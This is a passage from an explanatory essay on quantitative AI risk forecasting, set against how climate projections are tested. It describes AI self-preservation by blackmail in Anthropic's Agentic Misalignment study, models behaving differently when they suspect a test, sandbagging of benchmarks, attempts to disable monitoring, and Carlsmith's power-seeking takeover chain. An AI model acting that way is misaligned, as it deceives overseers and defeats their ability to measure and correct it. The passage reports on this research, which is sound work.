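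The figure of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey. Such surveys probably overstate the uplift. Programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's own survey gave a figure of around 2, and METR (2026) advised great caution about both numbers. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from standard economic assumptions that eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than 2. His argument supports Kokotajlo's choice but has the same weaknesses as counting code.

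These estimates also cover different people, tools and kinds of work. The trial studied experienced programmers working on open-source projects, while Anthropic's staff had stronger models and far more computing power to run them. Some estimates cover coding and others cover all of research, so two different figures could both be correct. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher becomes only 1.6 times as fast overall.

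The doubling time is the more important input, and the evidence for it is weaker. Kokotajlo started from Anthropic's surveys, in which average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually strong model, and then to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

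Somebody who distrusts the surveys can't put 1.04 into the formula and keep the five months, because that figure also comes mainly from the surveys. The trials don't provide a replacement. In the first one, AI slowed programmers down, so the part of uplift above 1 was negative, and repeatedly doubling a negative number never gives 19.

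## How could a model get from AI capability to catastrophe?

Even a perfect forecast of when AI will automate coding would not show how much harm will follow. Researchers have started to build models that estimate damage from capability. They have made the most progress on cyberattacks, because criminals have already caused losses that analysts can count. Losing control of an AI system has not yet caused a catastrophe, so models of that danger depend almost entirely on judgement.

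### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasters often don't define "catastrophe", and the definitions in use differ enormously. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to assess "catastrophic risk". Jackson and colleagues give the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though the law also counts serious injuries. Human extinction would cause about 160 million times as many deaths as the 50 in that threshold.

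Analysts have cases to study at the lower end. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which was made without modern AI, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, ten times the California threshold. But analysts can infer little about the likelihood of extinction from how often such events happen. Eight billion deaths is about eight tenfold increases from 50. If each tenfold increase makes an event half as likely, extinction is about 300 times less likely than a disaster that kills 50. If each makes it a tenth as likely, extinction is 160 million times less likely. Even if the records of small disasters fitted one of these patterns, nobody would know whether it held for the largest ones.

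A usable standard also needs a maximum rate. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and engineers can compare a design with that figure. SB 53 defines the event but sets no maximum probability for it.

Analysts also have to decide when to attribute harm to AI. A gang that used a chatbot to write one convincing email might have broken in without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the damage both without AI and with it.

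### From attacks to annual damage

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate the four factors for a world without AI, using past attacks and other records.
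4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by random sampling into a range for the annual damage.

The result is a projection of the damage at a given level of AI ability. It fills the gap that a damage function fills in climate economics, and that the AI Futures Model and GATE leave open. An invented example shows how the factors combine:

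| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $312 million |

The damage more than triples, although no single factor doubles, because 1.5 (groups) × 1.3 (attempts) × 1.6 (success rate) is 3.12. On a logarithmic scale, the better success rate accounts for 41% of the rise, the extra groups for 36% and the extra attempts for 23%.

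Modellers can split the chance of success further. Suppose the criminals have a 25% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of spreading through it once inside, and a 40% chance of extorting a payment once they have spread. Their overall chance of success is then 5%. If AI writes more convincing emails and raises the first figure to 40%, the overall chance becomes 8%. The whole increase comes from the first step, so training staff to spot such emails would address it.

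Each of these invented attacks does only $10 million of damage, far below the California threshold. To cover catastrophes, the modeller has to add rare, extreme outcomes. If one successful attack in 1,000 did $2 billion of damage, the chance of such an event would be about 1% a year without AI and 3% with it. Murray and colleagues admit that they handle extreme outcomes badly. Their experts estimate the average damage and how uncertain they are about that average, so the method probably underestimates risks in which a few huge events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately.

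### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI able to do every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. No single factor drove the increases across all the scenarios.

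The step from benchmark scores to crime is the weakest. No data connect the two, so the researchers had to rely on expert estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make up to 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, then discuss them with the others and revise them. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

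Repeating that for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and in places the human experts' estimated increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated one. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A future model might have reasons to play down the danger.

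In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that clumsy tools would get in the attackers' way, which is possible. But part of the drop came from how they expressed uncertainty. The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the best guess for the number of attacks without AI is 10, with a range of 1 to 100 and a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, which lowers the mean to about 12. The calculated damage roughly halves even though the expert thinks attacks will probably become more common.

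Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and these results justify the warning. They published the numbers so that experts could find the ones they disagree about. That purpose seems reasonable, and an earlier check slightly supports it. The team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and he was checking figures for attacks without AI, where experience is a better guide.

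The models also leave out most of what defenders might do with AI, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster. In the invented example, defences that cut the success rate from 8% to 4% would halve the damage to $156 million. The researchers also assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI systems. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that attackers can do so once safeguards improve.

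One part of the method is estimating what the damage would have been without AI. This will become harder as criminals use AI for more of their work, because analysts will have fewer attacks without AI to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers will then have to run experiments in which some recruits get AI help and others don't.

### When the errors are linked

As in Rasmussen's reactor study, the uncertainty in the total depends on whether the errors are independent. If each of the four factors in the invented example could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product is probably right to within a factor of about nine. The $312 million could then be anything from $35 million to $2.8 billion. If the errors all go the same way, the product could be off by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which gives a range of $4 million to $25 billion.

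The errors are probably linked, because an AI that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. Links can also change the central estimate. Imagine an attack with four steps and a 50% chance that the attackers have a very capable AI. They succeed at each step 80% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. The average for each step is 50%, so a modeller who treats the steps as independent gets 6% for the whole attack. The correct answer is 21%, because having the capable AI improves the attackers' chances at every step.

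Murray and colleagues partly allow for this. In each random draw, they take the estimates for all the factors from the same expert, so an expert who thinks AI is very dangerous contributes high figures throughout. But they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although they would expect more people to attempt attacks if they were easier.

They combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network can represent the capable AI in the example as one cause with four arrows, which gives the correct 21%. New evidence about one part, such as a benchmark score, updates the probabilities elsewhere. An earlier paper led by Jackson proposes a broader network that includes defences as well as attacks, and calculates the chance that a threat crosses a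 limit set by regulators.

Such networks quickly become too big to fill in. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. They also can't contain loops, such as the one between attackers and defenders, who each change their methods in response to the other. A modeller can get around this by including a separate copy of each side for every month, with arrows running only forwards in time, but a year then needs twelve copies of each side and many more guesses.

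Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid some of this precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows methods for assessing nuclear reactors. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting with a few chosen attacks. They trace paths forwards from each ability to possible harm, and backwards from each harm to the abilities it would require. They also consider harm that a system could cause through incompetence. Finally, they place the likelihood and severity of harm in broad bands.

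This search is more likely than a list based on past crimes to turn up an unfamiliar danger. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they make it hard to combine the probabilities of several steps. If the top of each band is ten times the bottom, the product of three probabilities could vary by a factor of 1,000.

### How much detail helps

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on these problems with 22 experts, and their paper lists more open questions than answers. One open question is how many factors a model should include. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten factors has 45. Estimating all those links may add more uncertainty than it removes. Several participants doubted that very detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because the detail could make the results look more accurate than they are.

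The participants also couldn't say how many scenarios are enough. Any list will miss some dangers, so many participants regarded the totals from current models as lower limits. They are right only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. A total that might be a lower limit is still useful for choosing which danger to tackle first, but much less so for a regulator who has to certify that a system is safe.

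The participants broadly agreed that the field will need several models for different purposes. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but the same answer about which of two safeguards would prevent more of it. That may be enough for somebody choosing between the safeguards. As with climate models, matching results are more convincing if the models don't share assumptions.

### Loss of control

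The method for cyberattacks multiplies a past frequency. For loss of control that frequency is zero, so multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this case has no baseline, but they expect the method to work because loss of control also involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. Modellers would first have to agree on the steps. Computer security has a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use, but nobody has compiled an equivalent for AI systems that escape control.

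The best-known attempt to list the steps is Carlsmith's 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each condition by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
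| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that stay aligned are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Here too, the estimate depends on which outcome counts as a catastrophe. The first four conditions alone give a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage, so the same beliefs support an estimate of either 14% or 5%.

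The total depends heavily on the third, fourth and fifth conditions, for which there is the least evidence. Setting all three at 80% gives a total of 25%, while setting them at 20% gives 0.4%. Totals from reviewers who gave their own figures for the conditions varied even more, from 0.00002% to over 77%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer with the highest overall estimate, also objected to the structure. He argued that long chains of conditions tend to produce low estimates because people judge each step without fully accepting that the earlier ones have happened. A catastrophe might also occur without meeting every condition. These are fair criticisms of any chain, but they don't establish how much higher the estimate should be. Carlsmith's list still has an advantage over a single guess, because readers can see whether two people disagree about how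 hard alignment is or about whether people could stop a system that had gone wrong.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned this kind of chain into a network. Its 2022 report connects debates about how people might build AI that matches human abilities, how fast it would then improve, whether training would give it goals of its own, whether safety research would succeed, and how people might lose control. Users can enter a probability for each part or, for some technical parts, use a smaller model instead, such as a forecast based on computing power.

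MTAIR's network can represent links between steps that a forecaster using a chain has to remember. For example, if AI improves very quickly, safety researchers have less time and one system is more likely to get far ahead of its rivals, so changing the assumed speed in the network changes several later probabilities together. But MTAIR contains hardly any more measurements than Carlsmith's list, so anyone who disagrees with its conclusion can get a different one by entering different guesses.

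### What tests of behaviour add

Developers test how often their models deceive people, disobey instructions or try to avoid oversight, and these rates could replace part of the guesswork about Carlsmith's fourth condition. Suppose people run an AI system a million times a day, it tries to disable its monitoring once in 100,000 runs, and other safeguards fail to stop 1% of those attempts. One attempt would succeed about every ten days. A modeller would then need to know how often a success leads to serious harm.

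Rates this low are hard to measure. If testers see no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. With a million daily runs, that would allow up to 3,000 attempts a day. The safeguards may also work less well than their average success rate suggests, because a capable system could wait for a moment when nobody was watching. Its attempts and the safeguards' failures would then be linked, like the failures of Rasmussen's control rods.

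The tests become less informative if a model suspects it is being tested. In a 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 the email assistant of an invented company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If a model with those two rates suspected a test nine times out of ten, testers would measure a blackmail rate of about 11%.

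Neither figure is a good estimate of behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic designed the situation to leave the model few other options, which probably made blackmail far more common. On the other hand, a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down, and testers can't then correct for it.

An AI system might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a benchmark. Murray and colleagues point out that every risk model that uses benchmark scores would then underestimate the risk. Adding more scenarios wouldn't help, because they would all start from the same false score. The chance that the tests are misleading could matter more than any other number in the calculation.

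### Should governments use these probabilities?

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers count similar past cases, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

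They don't think a forecaster's good record on other questions solves the problem. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in 10,000 times is barely penalized under the usual scoring rules, so a good score doesn't show skill with very small probabilities. They also object on principle that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a stranger's intuition isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

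A government may not need an accurate probability of catastrophe to decide whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, and a $10 billion testing programme would halve its probability. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.02%. In a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These estimates differ eightfold, but the programme would be worthwhile under either. A pause in AI development that cost $10 trillion and also halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 20%, which is well above both estimates.

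But the answer depends on the value placed on survival. If extinction is 100 times as bad as this example assumes, the pause becomes worthwhile at 0.2%, and even the superforecasters' median would justify it. With a high enough value, any probability above zero justifies any expense. Weitzman's argument about extreme warming had the same problem. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that probability estimates aren't enough to settle the most expensive choices.

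Governments still have to judge the risk. Anyone who rejects a pause because the evidence is poor is assuming that the danger is small enough to accept while waiting for better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies are the easy cases, since hardly anyone opposes a measure that is worthwhile whatever the risk. For harder cases, officials could publish how probable a catastrophe would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, and people could argue about whether the risk is that high.

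Their criticism also applies much less to the models of cyberattacks, which can be checked against recorded damage in a way that forecasts of extinction can't. Murray and colleagues note that if a model implies a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded damage hardly changes, its makers have to review their assumptions.

### Separating the story from the price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem: analysts can't give a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

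The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The American government sends insurers descriptions of hypothetical attacks and asks what they would cost. One describes a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and gives the street corner, time of day and wind direction. An insurer can look up which customers have buildings or workers in the affected area and add up the claims.

In the proposed process, an agency would collect the underwriters' estimates, combine them with evidence from real events, publish the result and commission another story. Each round would move one danger from the unimagined to the imagined. The benefit of a round is the expected loss that an ordinary analyst would have missed:

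missed loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the event happens per year, ξ is its average cost and π is the chance that the analyst would have considered it anyway. A disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If π is a quarter, the analyst misses $150 million of that.

The two teams should be independent because a writer who has spent weeks on a frightening story is likely to find it believable. Underwriters have no stake in the story and can decide that its probability is close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues think this could calm exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected dangers. Separate teams would also have helped with *AI 2027*, where the same people wrote the story and made the forecasts.

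The precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the terrorism exercise, the government mainly asks insurers to estimate the cost of an attack that it tells them to assume. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate the other half, the probability, and underwriters have no claims data on AI takeovers. The mathematical case for the process also depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out. If the underwriters panic, a case that Carpenter and colleagues consider, an analyst who ignored the story can do better. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss is finite, which Weitzman doubted for climate change.

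Any story this specific is also very unlikely to come true, so the agency would need to add up the probabilities of thousands of variations on the Atlanta bomb to estimate the chance of any such attack. It would count some dangers twice if the stories overlapped and miss others if they didn't cover every variation.

The stories may be more useful for prevention. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Even without agreeing on how likely this is, officials can go through the plot step by step and look for places to interrupt it, such as by watching for suspicious requests to AI systems or checking laboratories' supplies.

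Publishing the stories would let outsiders check them, but it could also give terrorists ideas. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI could read them to learn what people were prepared for, and then do something else. They therefore suggest keeping some secret, but then outsiders couldn't challenge the assumptions behind part of the estimate.

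## How are climate projections tested, and can AI forecasts be tested the same way?

In 2023, Cowen held up climate models as an example and said that they are "tested against data". Researchers can now test the oldest projections this way, because the years those projections describe have passed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed.

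Each comparison of projected and observed warming used only the years after the projection was published, because modellers may have tuned a model to match earlier years. It ran to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four had projected too much warming, including one by William Nordhaus, and three had projected too little.

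A good model can fail this test. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere would give the wrong temperature for 2017 if its makers had misjudged how much coal people would burn. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, discussed its results in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), where a reader compared climate modellers to a doctor who estimates the risk of cancer for people who smoke nothing, one pack a day or two packs a day. The doctor's estimates aren't wrong if a patient then smokes a pack and a half a day.

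### Separating wrong drivers from wrong responses

Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which asks how much a model warmed for each unit of forcing it received:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. That doubling produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, so a model that warms by 0.5 °C while its forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre has an implied TCR of 1.85 °C (0.5 × 3.7). The team calculated the same quantity for the real world from five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of the forcing. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this test.

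The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 study, which he presented to the US Senate. It ran one climate model under three scenarios. Scenario A had very high emissions, B was the one Hansen's team thought most plausible, and C assumed drastic cuts, with forcing roughly constant after 2000. Scenario B projected about 54% too much warming. Its forcing rose 27% too fast, mostly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons (gases such as CFCs). The model also responded about 21% too strongly to forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). On a logarithmic scale, the forcing error accounts for a little over half of the excess warming, and the model's response accounts for the rest. Scenario B still passed the second test, because the real forcing is too uncertain to rule out a response that strong.

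The study also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below 0. A projection of 50% more warming than occurred scores about 0.5.

| Projection | Score for temperature | Score for response | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Strong response, weak forcing |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 | None |
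| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 | Forcing rose 97% too fast |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing rose 27% too fast |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 | Forcing stopped rising |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Forcing rose 55% too fast |

Scenario C came from the same model as A and B, so its low score for response must come from a fault in the test. When forcing stops rising, the surface keeps warming for years because the ocean warms slowly. Temperature then rises with hardly any change in forcing, so the test makes the model look far too sensitive. The test works only when forcing rises fairly steadily, as it did in most of the projections.

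### Right answers from wrong models

Mitchell's projection has the opposite pattern from Hansen's. It was one of the best at predicting temperature and one of the worst at representing how the climate responds. Several models of the 1970s had the same two faults to a lesser degree. They responded too strongly because they assumed that the surface adjusts to extra forcing at once, without the ocean's delay, and their forcing was too weak because they left out every driver except carbon dioxide. These faults can offset each other. A hypothetical model that responds 40% too strongly to a forcing that is 30% too weak would get the warming almost exactly right, because 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98.

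Nic Lewis, who has argued for a low climate sensitivity, estimated the size of this effect in a comment on an article by the economist Ross McKitrick. Since 1970, total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. An early model that matched both the observed warming and the observed carbon dioxide must therefore have responded to forcing more than 50% too strongly. According to Hausfather and colleagues, Mitchell's was the only 1970s projection that got the growth in carbon dioxide right, so Lewis's argument applies fully to it. The others overestimated that growth, which partly made up for the gases they left out.

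McKitrick thinks the models' success may be a similar accident. He notes that temperatures in the 1970s were unusually low and that a natural swing may have added to the warming between then and 2008. A model that reproduced all of that warming with greenhouse gases alone would have to be too sensitive to them. This worry was reasonable in 2020 but is less convincing now. If a natural swing had caused much of the earlier warming, the trend should have slowed once the swing ended, but Foster and Rahmstorf found that warming has sped up.

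McKitrick's other main criticism is statistical. The forcing climbs steadily, while temperature, in his analysis, fluctuates around a trend. Two such series can seem closely related just because both rise, which makes the fitted ratio between them look more precise than it is. He instead estimated the response from yearly changes in temperature and forcing, and got ranges so wide that they included zero and negative values. He concludes that the records are too short to estimate the response.

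That goes too far, because yearly changes in temperature come mostly from weather and El Niño, and McKitrick concedes that his method discards much of the information about long-run effects. There is also a physical reason, independent of either regression, to expect temperature to follow forcing. But McKitrick is right that vague measurements make a test easy to pass. Roger Pielke Jr. made a related point in a comment he reposted under Schmidt's article. He found it laughable that Schmidt could call Hansen's projection and four successive IPCC projections right, because they contradict one another. They can all pass if the range is wide enough. The 17 projections were also all tested on the same few decades of Earth's history, so 14 passes are much weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

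The projections were less accurate about the drivers of warming than about the climate's response to them. Most overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million, but Hausfather and colleagues found no such consistent bias in how the models responded.

### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that whether a model such as Mitchell's is good depends on what it is for. Modellers know in advance that their models are false in many details, so no test can confirm a whole model, but a test can support the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Mitchell's was adequate for predicting the temperature of the following 30 years. It would have been a bad guide to how much a given cut in emissions would help, because that depends on the climate's response.

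The philosopher Wendy Parker, who also questioned what agreement among models proves, distinguishes a model's success on one occasion from its reliability over many. A wind farm's owner can establish a model's reliability directly by comparing hundreds of its daily forecasts with the power the turbines produced. For other purposes, a direct test is undesirable or impossible. Engineers don't want to wait for a reactor to leak to find out whether their model of drifting radioactive material works. Climate modellers project the climate under several emissions paths, at most one of which will happen, so they can't test the other projections against what happens.

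In such cases researchers test a model indirectly. The engineers can check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat land is only weak support if the reactor stands among hills. Parker also describes a Dutch team whose model of the Rhine delta runs to the end of this century. The team checked whether one component had correctly placed past lake levels above or below the point where serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts whether the resulting reduction in flood damage was plausible.

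Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, similarly distinguish two kinds of task. In a "weather-like" task, forecasters see enough outcomes to measure how far they can trust the model. In a "climate-like" task, the outcomes arrive too late to help with the decision, so people have to judge how the model relates to the world. They also have to allow for a "Big Surprise", meaning something important that the model can't produce. Running more simulations therefore can't show how probable such a surprise is.

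In 2013, the IPCC used expert judgement to allow for more uncertainty than its climate models showed. The models gave a 90% range for the temperature in 2100, but the experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. This raised the estimated chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger correction than many of the improvements modellers spend years on.

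Some AI forecasts resemble weather forecasts, and others resemble climate projections. Predictions of next year's test scores are like weather forecasts because companies release new models every few weeks, which gives forecasters frequent results to check. Predictions of catastrophe are like climate projections, but even harder to test. The planet warms gradually, so climate scientists get a partial result each decade, whereas forecasters may learn very little from another year in which people keep control of AI.

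### Grading *AI 2027*

Most AI forecasts are too vague to score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. It expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

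The results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the story's leading company reached that value in June. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The story's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project now estimates the real lead at two months or less.

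The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The project averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the project considers less informative. That is a sensible reason to average by category, though an outside examiner would have had to choose the method before seeing the results.

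For one prediction, it isn't clear which forecast to test. METR's time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace on the graph the team shared in April 2025, which contained an error. The graph seems the fairer standard for the forecast readers received, since they saw it at the time, but comparing growth with the model run is a better test of the model.

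The prediction about research uplift is also hard to grade, because the starting value was revised. Uplift means how much AI speeds up a company's software research as a whole. The forecasters set their starting value before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. They later decided that the value had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about what they had once believed it was in early 2025. Suppose somebody expects uplift to go from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and it goes from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase matches the prediction, but measured from the original starting value there was no progress. The AI Futures Project rightly counts this as a real sign of being behind schedule, but the mistake was in the starting value, not in the predicted speed of change.

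Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Faster progress explains only part of the rise, because the AI Futures Project had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the team had chosen. China merges its AI projects in the story's chapter for mid-2026, but it had not done so in reality. American companies had not achieved the security the story gives them either. The story was more accurate in putting the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, as the real gap was about seven months.

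The group's current forecasts will be harder to check. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He may be honestly stating what he knows, but nothing in the next few years could count heavily against his forecast. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so his forecast could prove clearly wrong by the end of the decade.

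Forecasters can also change the threshold a forecast depends on. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to faster growth in time horizons and partly to Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of the time horizon such an AI would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

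### The surprise of November 2026

In November the AI Futures Project's model failed a test in the other direction, by underestimating how much AI would speed up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution doesn't reach that level until five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

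A forecaster who makes many predictions should expect a few 4% events, but the group took this one as a sign that the model was wrong. They looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The group's members now all expect that in 2027 AI will probably outperform the best human research teams, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. For one of their new estimates, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The IPCC similarly gave more weight to climate models that matched observed warming. The risk is that the remaining histories are rare outcomes of a model whose equations may be wrong, and that they match the 1.7 figure for the wrong reasons.

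The observation is also far less certain than a temperature measurement. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI is between about 1.2 and 2.4, and the low end would have been much less surprising. The estimate covers one company, and a late switch to a new training method could explain some of the change. The August grade of 70–90% and the November finding measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show how much the assessment of one scenario can change in three months.

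### What forecasters got right about 2025

A wider test comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would change during 2025. Most of them were fairly new to the field, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
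|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

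The forecasters did well on most of the tests but badly on outcomes outside them, such as revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on data from August 2024. By the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The result was 1.9 times the forecast. The outdated starting figure explains roughly half of that error, a factor of 1.36 (6.4 / 4.7), and faster growth than expected explains the rest, a factor of 1.4.

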